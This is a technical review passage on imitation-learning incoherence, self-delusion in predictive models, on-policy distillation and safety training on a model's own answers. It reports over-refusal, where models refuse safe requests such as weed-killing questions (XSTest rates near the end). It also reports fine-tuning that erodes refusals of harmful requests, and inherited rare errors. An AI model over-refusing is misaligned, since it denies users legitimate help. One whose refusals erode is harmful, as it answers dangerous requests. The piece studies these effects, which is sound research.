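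Their example is a game in which the player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds earn a reward of 1. If the first card is a heart, the reward is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, whatever the later cards are. Any other sequence earns 0. The best strategy is to play three diamonds, which always wins.

Suppose a model learns from players who choose every card at random. Out of 800 games, they open 400 with a heart and win 200 of those. They open the other 400 with a diamond and win only the 100 in which they play two more diamonds. To get good play, the developer asks the model to predict the cards of a player who went on to win. Of the 300 winning games, 100 opened with a diamond, so the model opens with a diamond a third of the time.

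Yet after opening with a diamond, this model always plays two more, because every winning game that began with a diamond continued that way. A diamond opening is therefore worth 1 to the model, but it chooses its first card as if the opening were worth 1/4, its value to a random player. Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence. A sure-footed walker would make the same mistake by taking the road because most people who tried the ledge fell off.

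A larger model or more games by the same players wouldn't help, because one third is the right prediction for those players. With better players in the data, the model would open with a diamond more often, about 49% of the time if one player in ten always played three diamonds. The problem gets worse when a plan needs more correct moves in a row. In a ten-round version that requires ten diamonds, only one in 512 of the random players who opened with a diamond would win, and the model would open with one about 0.4% of the time.

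### Retraining on its own games

The remedy is to let the model play, keep the games it wins and train it on those.

| Player | Chance of opening with a diamond | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Random players | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Model asked for winning play | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| After one round of retraining | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| After two rounds | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| After three rounds | 4/5 | 9/10 |

If the first model plays 300 games, it opens 100 with a diamond and wins them all. It opens the other 200 with a heart and wins 100. The winning games are evenly split, so the retrained model opens with a diamond half the time. Each further round again discards half of the heart games and none of the diamond games, so the odds of a diamond opening double. In general:

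new odds = old odds × (chance of winning after a diamond) / (chance of winning after a heart)

With the model's own games, the last factor is 1 divided by 1/2, or 2. With the random players' games, it was 1/4 divided by 1/2, or 1/2, so the model's odds started at 1 to 2. In the ten-round version, the odds would start at 1 to 256, and eight rounds of retraining would be needed to make them even.

Retraining works here because the model still plays some diamonds. If it always chose the opening that won more often for random players, it would open every game with a heart and win half of them. None of its own games would then show what happens after it plays a diamond.

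*Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (Karwowski and Douglas, 2025), a follow-up by two of the researchers, proves that retraining is equivalent to filtering the original data more strictly if each action always leads to the same next state, as in the card game. Suppose the developer keeps a random player's sequence of cards only if it wins four times in a row. Three diamonds always pass this test, but a sequence that starts with a heart passes only one time in 16. Four-fifths of the sequences kept start with a diamond, the same share as after three rounds of retraining.

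### Incoherence and convergence

Let π be a policy and R = 1 a win. Asking for winning play produces a new policy:

G(π)(a|s) = p(a | s, R = 1)

This is the probability that a player following π took action a in state s, given that the player went on to win. Douglas and colleagues define the incoherence of π as the KL divergence of the new policy from the old one, added up over all states:

κ(π) = Σ KL(G(π)(·|s) ‖ π(·|s))

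A model's incoherence is zero if asking it for a win doesn't change how it plays. Repeating the step G provably leads to an optimal policy in the limit, where incoherence falls to zero. The proof assumes a finite number of states, actions and steps, and a single reward of 0 or 1 at the end. It also assumes that the starting policy gives every action some chance in every state, and that each round reproduces the winning games' probabilities exactly, which a real network can only approximate.

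Incoherence does not necessarily fall at every round. For the opening card, it is 0.057 for the random players and 0.059 for the first model, even though the first model wins far more often.

Karwowski and Douglas later changed the definition to separate coherence from good play. They distinguish choosing actions that lead to success if the later choices are like those in the data from choosing actions that lead to success if the model itself makes the later choices. In their example, a runner can take a forest path, which succeeds three times in four, or a ridge, which leads to the finish or into a chasm depending on a later turn. Random runners survive the ridge half the time, so a model asked for success takes it 40% of the time. The model would always make the right turn, and accounting for that would raise the figure to 57%. That policy is coherent under the new definition, but the best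 policy is to take the ridge every time.

They also prove that a round of retraining never lowers the average return. In 140 small, randomly generated problems, returns rose as incoherence fell, with an average correlation of 0.98 over four rounds.

### Tic-tac-toe

Douglas and colleagues tested retraining with a Decision Transformer, a model that predicts the next move from the earlier moves and the result the developer asks for. They trained a small one (2.68 million parameters) on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe. Then they asked it to win against an opponent that moved at random, and retrained it twice on its own games.

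Counting a draw as half a win, the model's score when moving first rose from 0.71 to 0.82 and then 0.83. Its score when moving second rose from 0.62 to 0.68 and stayed there, even though it had moved first in all the retraining games. But its measured incoherence when moving first fell from 4.48 to 4.05 and then rose to 4.63. This doesn't contradict the theory, which guarantees less incoherence only in the limit, but it means the experiment can't show whether the model improved because it became less cautious or because it had more practice.

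Douglas and colleagues suggest that developers could deliberately make a powerful model over-cautious for safety, by choosing training data that makes it underestimate its ability to carry out complicated plans. This would be a fragile safeguard. The model would avoid plans that people in the data tend to get wrong, which are not necessarily the harmful ones, and reinforcement learning on its own attempts would tend to remove the caution.

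### A guess that becomes evidence

The card-playing model is wrong about its later moves. A model that learns by prediction can also draw false conclusions from its own earlier moves. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this second error an auto-suggestive delusion.

Douglas and colleagues give the example of an expert trader who knows whether a stock is about to rise or fall, and who buys before every rise and sells before every fall. A model learns from a record of the trades and profits, but the record doesn't include what the expert knew. When the model trades, it can only guess, so it buys half the time and sells half the time. Because every trade in the record made a profit, the model predicts with certainty that its own trade will too, when the real chance is 50%.

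The expert's decision to buy was evidence that the stock would rise, because the expert knew. The model's decision to buy is evidence of nothing. Ortega and colleagues express this with the "do" notation from the theory of causation, which marks an action that someone imposes from outside:

- P(profit | the expert buys) = 1
- P(profit | do(buy)) = 1/2

A model that uses the first line for its own actions is deluded, and training it on more recordings of the expert won't correct this. The problem disappears if the model's input includes what the expert saw.

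They also show how a delusion can persist despite bad results. A gambling machine has five arms, of which the best pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows the best arm pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. If the model treats its own pull as the expert's, the pull multiplies the odds that this arm, rather than any given other arm, is the best by 0.6/0.1 = 6. A loss should divide those odds by 3. The pull and the loss together double the odds, so the model becomes more confident in an arm each time it pulls it and loses. In one printed run of 20 rounds, the model never pulled the best arm. It pulled the same wrong arm 19 times and won only five times. When the model learned only from the payouts and not from its own pulls, it moved towards the best arm in all three printed runs.

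The same kind of delusion could occur when a language model gives a citation. In an example from Douglas and colleagues, a model has no information about who wrote a research paper and outputs a guess, "Maxwell". People who name an author have usually checked, so text that names Maxwell is normally good evidence that Maxwell wrote the paper. The model then continues as if Maxwell were the author and may add more false details.

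Training a model on its own outputs can correct this, but only if the training data include what really happened. Ortega and colleagues point out that a model that learns from its own unchecked text will only confirm its delusions. They propose using an expert's corrections, as in DAgger, but the expert must have the information the model lacks.

Douglas and colleagues used real outcomes instead, in a game with a 15-switch padlock. Ten switches always had the same correct setting, and the last five changed from game to game. The model learned from experts who knew the whole code, so it predicted success after setting those five even though it was guessing. Retraining on its own attempts, including the failures, reduced the measured delusion from 1.39 to 0.18, which means it became much better at predicting whether the lock would open. Its accuracy at opening the lock hardly changed, rising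 from 16.3% to 17.1%.

### Evidence from language models

These experiments used small models and artificial games. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 found similar behaviour in language models, though not always for the same reason.

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of whether a model treats its own guess as evidence. Gemma 3 12B chose between two latitudes for a city, then answered again after receiving advice that supposedly came from another model. It changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer, and 32.5% when that answer was hidden. Seeing its first answer also raised its confidence, although this gave it no new information about the city.

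This resembles the Maxwell example, but the explanation may be different. When Kumaran and colleagues told the model that the visible answer came from another model, the effect disappeared. If the model had been mistaking its own words for somebody else's knowledge, it should have given that answer some weight too. They suggest instead that the model was trying to stay consistent with itself. It didn't always keep its first answer, though, and it gave opposing advice more than twice the weight that the advice's stated accuracy justified.

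Models also seem able to recognise their own text. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) found that chat models predict the next token with more certainty when continuing their own answers than when continuing another model's. A version of Llama with only pretraining showed no such difference. In principle, a chat model could therefore learn to discount its own guesses. But recognition made the models' predictions more certain, and the study didn't test whether it helped them avoid false conclusions.

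In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) examined unsupported claims in long answers. In the smallest Qwen3 model, an unsupported claim was 1.08 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one. This ratio rose with model size, reaching 1.71 in the model with 8 billion parameters, although the larger models made fewer unsupported claims overall. The models' uncertainty rose at the first unsupported claim but halved within one token, as one would expect if the model then treated its guess as fact. The clustering doesn't seem to arise only because some parts of an answer are harder than others, since using a stronger model to steer the choice of words between two claims prevented 21% to 60% of the second unsupported claims.

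*LLMs are Greedy Agents* provides a parallel to the gambling machine. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma 2 models a history of button presses chosen by a random program, with one button repeated many times. The 2-billion-parameter model chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, even when its reward was low. The 27-billion-parameter model did so only 14% of the time, but it tended to settle for the best button it had seen without trying the rest. Reinforcement learning on the models' own reasoning made them explore more.

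The evidence for over-caution is weaker. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked models how long tasks would take them. GPT-5's estimates were typically 6.1 times too long and GPT-4o's 3.6 times. The models often gave the minutes a human would need for work that took them seconds. Two small open models tended to guess too low. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, found that forecasts made by newer agents, including GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, were also mostly too high.

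These models may be predicting their own speed from people's, much as the card-playing model chooses its opening from other players' results. But expecting to be slow is different from expecting to make mistakes, and current models tend to overestimate their chances of success. Neither study tested whether the forecasts led a model to turn down a plan it could have carried out. Karwowski and Douglas suggest testing this more directly by training a model on chess games by players of known ability. Researchers could then calculate whether it chooses moves that suit those players' later play or its own.

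## Distillation on the student's own text

When the card-playing model retrained on its winning games, it learned which games had gone well but not which card had decided them. On-policy distillation gives more detailed feedback because a stronger and usually larger teacher model scores every token the student writes. As in DAgger, the learner gets expert feedback on the situations it reaches itself.

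One round works as follows:

1. The student writes an answer to a prompt, drawing each token at random from its own probabilities.
2. The teacher reads the answer and gives, for each token, the probability that it would have written that token after the same preceding text.
3. The training program scores each token by the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's.
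4. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely. The student then writes new answers.

Suppose the student gave a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 5%. The score is ln(0.05/0.5), or about −2.3. If both give the same probability, the score is zero.

Thinking Machines show the teacher's scores for a student's answer to a question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student treated it as an arithmetic problem and ignored that ice melts. The teacher penalised the tokens that began the misguided steps. It did not penalise the wrong final answer, because that followed predictably from the text before it.

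Two older methods each have half of this combination:

| Method | Who writes the text | Feedback on an answer of 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the teacher's finished answers | Teacher | 1,000 tokens to imitate |
| Reinforcement learning on a final score | Student | One score |
| On-policy distillation | Student | 1,000 scores |

In Thinking Machines' chess comparison, the novice now has a coach who grades every move in the novice's own games. The method takes fairly little compute, because the small student model generates the text, which is the slow part, and the large teacher model only processes it once. The teacher can also score an unfinished answer, whereas a final score is available only when the answer is complete.

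### The two directions of KL divergence

Averaged over the tokens that the student might write next, the score in step 3 is the negative of a KL divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same tokens, the definition is:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) ln (P(x) / Q(x))

The KL divergence KL(P ‖ Q) is zero if P and Q are identical and positive otherwise, but swapping them usually changes its value. Forward KL, KL(teacher ‖ student), averages over the tokens the teacher would write, while reverse KL, KL(student ‖ teacher), averages over the tokens the student would write.

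Suppose that two possible next tokens are good and a third is bad, and the teacher gives them probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. A small student may be unable to match this exactly. Here are two imperfect students:

| Student's probabilities | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 0.96, 0.02, 0.02 | 1.24 | 0.58 |

Forward KL is lower for the student that spreads its probability evenly, even though it writes the bad token a third of the time. The other student almost never writes the second good token, which alone adds 0.49 × ln(0.49/0.02), or 1.57, to its forward KL. Reverse KL is lower for the student that nearly always writes the same good token, because the bad token adds 1/3 × ln(0.333/0.02), or 0.94, to the even student's reverse KL.

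Forward KL therefore mainly penalises a student for leaving out things the teacher would write, and reverse KL for writing things the teacher wouldn't. The choice between them is separate from the choice of whose text to train on. A student can write its own answers and still train with forward KL at every token.

### Early versions, and the tokens that come later

*On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) presented the method as a form of imitation learning with an expert available. The teacher had about 3 billion parameters and the students had 77 to 800 million. Training on the students' own text produced 2.1 times the improvement of older forms of distillation on summarising, 1.7 times on translation and 1.9 times on arithmetic. The best direction of KL depended on the task. Reverse KL often gave better but less varied answers.

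In *MiniLLM*, Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023) chose reverse KL. They also credited each token with the scores of all the tokens after it, so their student accounted for its own later mistakes, much as SARSA does. Because scores are mostly negative, adding them up usually gave longer answers a lower total, and students learned to give empty answers. Gu and colleagues corrected for this by averaging the later scores over the remaining length. They also noticed that some students wrote repeated phrases, which the teacher scored highly. To counter this, they mixed the teacher's probabilities into the student's, with a weight of 20%, while the student wrote.

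Thinking Machines, whose method ignores later scores, found that including them didn't help. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*. A method that ignores later scores doesn't minimise the divergence over whole answers, but its updates are much less noisy. In the worst case, their variance grows with the square of the answer's length, or with the fourth power if every later score counts. Doubling the length would then multiply the variance by 4 instead of 16. In a small simulated task, a learner that counted all later scores drifted instead of moving towards its target.

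### Cost and accuracy

In the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) compared on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning. They first trained a student with 8 billion parameters to copy answers from larger models, then continued its training with each method separately. The table shows the results on AIME 2024, a mathematics exam with 30 problems.

| Training | Average accuracy | Problems solved at least once in 64 attempts | GPU hours |
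|---|---|---|---|
| Copying only | 55.0% | 90.0% | Not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 90.0% | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 93.3% | 1,800 |

Distillation gave higher accuracy with a tenth of the computing time. The difference in the third column is a single problem on a 30-problem exam, which is weak evidence for Yang and colleagues' view that distillation expanded the student's reasoning ability. The saving in computing time also depends on having a stronger teacher, and theirs had already gone through reinforcement learning.

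Thinking Machines repeated the experiment in a simpler form. Their student scored 60% on the same exam after copying answers to 400,000 prompts, and about 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised its score to 70%. They estimate that copying alone would have needed about 2 million prompts to get that far. By that estimate, distillation took about a ninth as much computation as copying if the teacher's answers already existed, and about a thirtieth as much if the teacher had to generate them.

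Thinking Machines also trained a model by reinforcement learning and used it to teach a copy of the starting model. The copy caught up in under 10 steps, while the original training had taken 70. They suggest that most of the effort in reinforcement learning goes into searching for a good strategy, and that distillation can skip the search once one is known.

The teacher can also be an earlier version of the student. When Thinking Machines trained a model on company documents and chat, its score on questions about the company rose from 18% to 36%, but its instruction-following score fell from 85% to 79%. Distillation from the original model then raised the instruction-following score to 83% without erasing the new knowledge. The same approach might restore other behaviour that later training has weakened, such as refusals of harmful requests.

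Copying a model's own stored answers is an inadequate substitute. In another test, it made a 32-billion-parameter model worse at following instructions. One likely reason is that each update changes the model, so the stored answers gradually stop matching what it would write now.

### Teachers on unfamiliar text

On-policy distillation trains the student on its own text, which is familiar to the student but may be text that the teacher would never write. Fu and colleagues found that when a 7-billion-parameter student got stuck repeating itself, a teacher of the same size gave the repeated tokens high probabilities, so the tokens of a worthless answer scored well. The probabilities were presumably high because text that has already repeated itself several times is likely to do so again.

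They proposed comparing the two models' probabilities for several of the teacher's most likely next tokens, instead of only for the token the student wrote. The student's average over five mathematics tests was 28.2 before training, 36.4 after standard distillation and 41.7 with this change. However, two of the tests were exams with only 30 problems each, and seven more problems solved on those exams account for 4.7 of the 5.3 points gained over standard distillation.

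Fu and colleagues also tested a simpler correction, which brought the average to 40.7. Teacher and student can split the same marker, such as the tag that opens a model's reasoning, into different tokens. The teacher then gives the student's tokens a low score, even though it would have written the same marker itself. The correction leaves such tokens out of the training. When the student trained alternately on mathematics and a household task, the correction raised the mathematics average only from 34.8 to 36.6, compared with 41.7 for their main method.

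*On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) examines how quickly a teacher's guidance becomes less useful as the student's answer gets longer. In one test, a 4-billion-parameter teacher completed answers started by a 0.6-billion-parameter student. The more the student had already written, the closer the teacher's accuracy fell to the student's. Training on only the first 30% of each answer worked about as well as training on all of it, while training on the last 30% taught the student almost nothing.

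As with DAgger, the teacher's advice helps little if the teacher can't recover from the student's mistakes, and teachers often can't recover when they take over a long, mistaken solution.

The proposed remedy gives each token a weight:

weight = 1 − (disagreement before this token) / (disagreement in the whole answer)

Disagreement here is the sum of the absolute values of the scores. The first token has a weight of 1, and later tokens get less weight as disagreement adds up. With a 4-billion-parameter student and a 30-billion-parameter teacher, weighted distillation reached 49.3% accuracy on AIME 2025 after 10 training steps, compared with 42.4% for standard distillation. By the end of training, the gap had narrowed to 49.7% versus 48.0%, so the weights mainly made learning faster. One disadvantage is that the student gets less practice in recovering from its own mistakes, which was a reason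 for training on its own text.

### Which of the teacher's errors the student picks up

A competent teacher may still make recurring errors. In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to make a known error and measured whether students acquired it. The task was to return a list of eight scored items, and the teachers learned to stop after the seventh about 20% of the time. Before distillation, the students almost never made this error. All the students then trained on their own text, some with forward KL and some with reverse KL.

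After 42 training steps, forward KL had raised the students' error rate by 13 to 23 percentage points across four model families, while reverse KL had raised it by less than 0.05 points.

The explanation is that reverse KL changes a token's probability in proportion to how likely the student already is to write it. Let q be the teacher's probability of stopping early and p the student's, and let logit(x) stand for ln(x/(1 − x)). In a simplified model, each visit to the decision pushes the student towards the error with a strength of:

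- Forward KL: 2(q − p)
- Reverse KL: 2p(1 − p)(logit q − logit p)

With q = 0.2 and p = 0.0007, the update has a strength of 0.40 under forward KL and 0.008 under reverse KL, a fiftyfold difference. Real networks did not learn at the speeds this model predicts, because an update for one token also affects others. But when Li and colleagues enlarged reverse KL's updates at this one decision to the size of forward KL's, the students learned the error.

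Reverse KL delays such errors but doesn't reliably block them. With five times as much training, three of eight runs with one Qwen3 student reached the teacher's error rate. Students that already made the error occasionally were much more vulnerable. One such student's error rate rose from 1.3% to about 21% within the original 42 steps.

A common test has the model choose the most likely token every time. This test missed the inherited error in the Qwen3 students, because an action with a probability of 20% is seldom the most likely one. Li and colleagues recommend also testing randomly sampled answers, and checking before distillation how often the student already makes each of the teacher's errors. They studied only small errors in lists and database queries, but a rare harmful behavior could pass to a student in the same way.

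### Students that do not learn from better teachers

The property that delays rare errors can also keep a student from learning good behaviour it rarely shows. *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compared two students that learned from the same teacher. One was the model from which the teacher had been developed, and it learned well. The other gave little probability to the tokens the teacher preferred. It improved only slightly in many situations and moved further from the teacher in some.

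They traced one failure to the marker this second student used to end its answers. The teacher gave this marker almost no probability, so it scored −22.5. Training therefore made the student less likely to use the marker, but didn't teach it how the teacher ended answers. The student's answers became long and repetitive. The two models' next-token predictions then matched closely, because both predicted more repetition.

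One very bad score can also disturb the rest of training, because every token's update changes the same network. When Zhang and colleagues updated a model on a single token, that token's probability nearly always moved in the direction of its score. In ordinary training, this happened only about half the time.

One remedy is to have the student copy some of the teacher's answers first, as in the Qwen3 training. Another is to use forward KL wherever the student gives too little probability to what the teacher prefers. Zhang and colleagues found that the second method improved average accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 points in mathematics and 2.9 to 3.4 points in coding. But in Li and colleagues' experiment, forward KL passed on rare errors in those same situations. A student that learns missing skills this way will probably also learn the teacher's rare mistakes faster.

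Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?*, question whether the gains come from the teacher at all. They had three teachers score a small student's final answers to 500 mathematics problems, with one correct and one incorrect attempt at each. The teacher with 4 billion parameters penalised a correct answer or rewarded an incorrect one in 30.6% of cases. The largest, with 235 billion, did so in 50.6%, because it penalised 97.8% of the correct answers and 96.6% of the incorrect ones.

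This measure underrates the teachers because it depends only on the final answer. In the ice-cube example, the teacher put the penalty in the right place, several steps earlier. But Ding and Zhang also found that students improved about equally when they trained only on answers with a wrong sign. They then removed the teacher and gave a fixed score of −0.5 to the 20% of tokens to which the student had assigned the lowest probability, which worked about as well as standard distillation. A version with larger penalties where the student was more uncertain raised accuracy on AIME 2024 to 50.0%, compared with 35.1% for standard distillation.

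An unlikely token that the student happens to draw is a kind of slip. Penalising such tokens resembles lowering the rate of random moves on the cliff, which helps a learner that already knows the route. But distillation must do more than suppress unlikely tokens, because Li and colleagues' students became more likely to make a particular error that they had seldom made before. Fewer slips may explain much of the student's higher accuracy, while the student may still pick up particular habits from its teacher.

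### A model as its own teacher

In self-distillation, the student and teacher start as the same model, but the teacher is given extra information, usually a worked solution. The student is given only the problem and writes an answer, which the teacher then scores. This removes the need for a larger teacher. The obvious explanation for why it works is that the teacher has the answer.

Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, tested this explanation by showing the teacher the solution to a different problem. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 28.5% on AIME 2024 before training, 45.0% after ordinary self-distillation and 55.8% when the teacher saw only the other problem's solution. The unrelated solution gave the highest average in eight of nine combinations of model and exam.

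The teacher did need a suitable example. When the teacher of a 4-billion-parameter student saw no solution at all, the student's accuracy fell from 23.2% to 1.2%. When the teacher saw only the final answer, accuracy was 18.7%. Worked physics problems were a poor substitute for worked mathematics problems and often led to endless repetition. Ichihara and colleagues suggest that a worked solution changes how the teacher reasons and when it stops, whether or not it reveals the answer. Revealing the answer might even hurt, possibly for the same reason as in the previous section's trader example. A teacher that knows the solution can favour steps that are safe only for someone who knows it, and the student would have to guess.

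Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, measured directly whether a teacher's advice leads to correct answers. At selected points in an answer, they tried different next tokens, had the student finish the answer many times from each, and counted how often the result was correct. They scored, from −1 to 1, how closely the direction of the teacher's advice matched the direction that would most improve the student's chances.

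For a student with 1.7 billion parameters on a reading test, the average score was 0.058 when the student's answer was wrong and 0.001 when it was right, so the teacher's advice was only slightly helpful on wrong answers and close to useless on right ones. Some disagreements between teacher and student were only about style, such as whether to write "4" or "four". No single teacher was best in every case. Showing this student's self-teacher a summary of the solution instead of the full text nearly doubled the score, but slightly lowered it for a smaller student.

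The measure counts the student's later mistakes because the student finishes every answer itself. The teacher's probabilities, by contrast, reflect how the teacher would continue.

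## Safety training on a model's own answers

Developers often keep training a model after teaching it to refuse harmful requests, and this later training can weaken the refusals even if it has nothing to do with safety. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports that fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on a public set of conversation summaries raised its rate of harmful answers to dangerous requests from 1.5% to 23.4%. The same training raised a Gemma model's rate only from 1.8% to 2.0%.

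The summaries came from outside the model. A model trained on a new task using its own answers tends to keep more of its existing abilities, and may also keep more of its safe behaviour.

### Forgetting

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much models forget under reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools, and a robot model on picking up a can. They tried many settings for each method to find the best trade-offs between learning the new task and keeping old abilities. With reinforcement learning, the models learned the new task and kept nearly all their old abilities, while with supervised fine-tuning they reached the same level on the new task only by getting worse at other things. In mathematics, even small gains from supervised fine-tuning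 came with large losses in other abilities.

The two methods differ in more than the source of the answers. Reinforcement learning also uses the model's wrong answers, by making them less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues separated these factors by comparing four methods on the chemistry questions:

| Source of the answers | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
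| Elsewhere | Supervised fine-tuning | SimPO |

The two methods that used the model's own answers caused little forgetting, less than the two that used outside answers. Learning from wrong answers made little difference.

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) reached the same conclusion with other models and tasks. In one test, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters learned to combine given numbers into a target number. Supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's answers raised its accuracy by 10.4 points but lowered its average score on other tasks by 29.2 points. REINFORCE, a simple method that uses the model's own answers, raised accuracy by 11.9 points without lowering the average on other tasks. GRPO, a more elaborate method, raised accuracy by 29.2 points, also without lowering that average. The other tasks included two sets of safety tests, but the averages don't show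 how much of the loss was in safety.

Developers often add a penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point during reinforcement learning, and that penalty could have explained the result. Chen and colleagues removed it and found about the same amount of forgetting, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions.

Supervised fine-tuning preserves old behaviour less well even though it minimises forward KL, which, as the previous section explained, penalises a model for leaving things out. Chen and colleagues explain this with a simulation in which bell curves represent a model's behaviour. When the model has only one curve, training has to move that curve towards the new task, and forward KL preserves slightly more of the old behaviour than reverse KL does. When the model has two, reverse KL can move one curve to the new task and leave the other almost unchanged, while forward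 KL also takes some probability from the old behaviour. The second case is probably closer to a real language model, which has many kinds of behaviour. But even in that case, a model trained with reverse KL began to forget when the new task was far from anything it already did.

### Staying close to the starting model

Shenfeld and colleagues think training on a model's own answers helps because it changes the model less. They studied this with a small network that is given an image of a handwritten digit and has to output any even digit if the one shown is even, or any odd digit if it is odd, so many different policies can be perfectly accurate.

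Suppose the network sees a 4, and outputs "4" with a probability of 60%, "8" with 20% and odd digits with the remaining 20%. If it practises on its own answers and keeps the correct ones, it moves towards 75% for "4" and 25% for "8". A set of outside examples might instead label every such image "8". Both policies are always right, but their KL divergences from the starting policy are very different:

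- Own correct answers: ln(1/0.8) = 0.22
- Always "8": ln(1/0.2) = 1.61

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, reinforcement learning with a reward of 0 or 1 ends at whichever perfectly accurate policy diverges least from the starting policy. In the digit experiment, divergence also predicted how much the network forgot of its earlier training in recognising clothes. Forward divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, and reverse divergence, which the proof uses, explained 93%. In language models, forward divergence explained 71%.

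If this account is right, it shouldn't matter who writes the answers, as long as they are close to what the model would write. Two further results support this. Supervised fine-tuning on labels chosen for minimum divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. And a model trained to copy the answers of a model that had gone through reinforcement learning forgot no more than that model had.

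Chen and colleagues found a weaker relationship, with a correlation of 0.52 between divergence and forgetting. For example, when a small Llama model learned general knowledge questions, training on its own stored answers caused less divergence than training on a larger model's answers (39.3 against 48.4), but more forgetting (34.6 points against 28.9). There is good evidence that practice on its own answers reduces a model's forgetting, but less agreement about why.

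Chen and colleagues conclude that an agent's own data is safer to learn from than the internet or other agents' experience. Whether that holds depends on how the agent already behaves, because training that stays close to the starting model should also preserve its harmful habits, unless the new task happens to penalise them.

### Stale samples

The small Llama model forgot so much partly because its stored answers went out of date during training, as also happened when Thinking Machines tested the same shortcut.

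Chen and colleagues tested how recent the answers have to be by having Qwen models write new ones at the start of each epoch (one pass through the training prompts). Supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers roughly matched or exceeded the accuracy of training on a larger model's answers, with little or no forgetting. Answers written before training were not enough. Writing new answers once per epoch takes much less computation than writing them at every update, as reinforcement learning usually does.

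Another way to deal with staleness is to reweight old answers by importance sampling, the method that valued a careful walk from a record of careless ones. The weight is called the importance ratio:

ratio = probability of the answer now / probability when the model wrote it

If an answer had a probability of 2% when the model wrote it and has a probability of 3% now, the ratio is 1.5. The answer gets 1.5 times the weight because the current model would write it 1.5 times as often.

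The ratio for a whole answer is the product of the ratios for its tokens, so small changes compound. If each token has become just 1% more likely, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a ratio of 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, and would outweigh the rest of the training data. Training programs therefore often use a separate ratio for each token and limit its effect, for instance when it falls outside the range 0.8 to 1.2. This keeps training stable, but it corrects only part of the staleness, and no ratio can help with answers that the old model never wrote.

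### Refusals

A model that learns to refuse harmful requests often starts refusing safe ones too, such as a question about how to kill weeds. Training a model on its own answers doesn't automatically prevent this over-refusal.

López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation but still answer factual questions about politics. The model was instructed to refuse and wrote the refusals used for training, which a guard model checked. One version, trained only on these refusals, refused 84.8% of manipulative requests, up from 9.5%. But it also refused 74% of the questions in XSTest, a set of 250 safe requests that sound dangerous, up from 2%.

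They countered this by adding about 5,000 harmless requests with helpful answers. When the answers came from an outside dataset, the model refused 15.2% of the XSTest questions (38). When the model had answered almost the same requests itself, it refused 5.2% (13). With a different set of refusals, the rate fell from 25.2% to 4.4%. However, the model also gave somewhat more unsafe replies to harmful requests.

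With both sets of answers, training kept the model's probabilities at each token close to those of the original model, rather than teaching it to copy the answers. Training on outside answers preserved its behaviour on text it would seldom write, while training on its own answers preserved its behaviour on text it does write. This difference resembles the one between behaviour cloning and DAgger, and may explain part of the improvement. But López-Ávila and colleagues also used the guard model to check the new answers and not the outside ones, so they can't tell how much of the improvement came from the source and how much from the checking.

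*PolicyAlign* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used self-distillation on harmful requests, giving a written safety policy only to the teacher. The table shows results averaged over three models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

| Training | Who writes the answers | Unsafe replies | Safe requests answered | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 24.9% | 94.3% | 40.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Another model | 5.8% | 78.3% | 35.3% |
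| GRPO | The model itself | 5.5% | 82.5% | 39.8% |
| PolicyAlign | The model itself | 4.9% | 89.7% | 40.5% |

Supervised fine-tuning lowered the models' general ability by nearly 5 points, while GRPO and PolicyAlign, which train on the models' own answers, barely lowered it, as the research on forgetting would predict. GRPO answered only about 4 points more of the safe requests than supervised fine-tuning did, and PolicyAlign answered 11 points more. Most of PolicyAlign's advantage on over-refusal must therefore come from something other than training on the models' own answers. It could be the feedback on every token, or PolicyAlign's selection of requests on which the policy would change the model's behaviour most.

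*SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) creates a teacher by adding a fixed pattern to a model's internal activations, which makes the model refuse every request, including harmless ones. The student writes its own answers to just 100 harmful requests. Training then adjusts only the probabilities of 50 tokens typical of refusals, so that the rest of the student's behaviour changes as little as possible.

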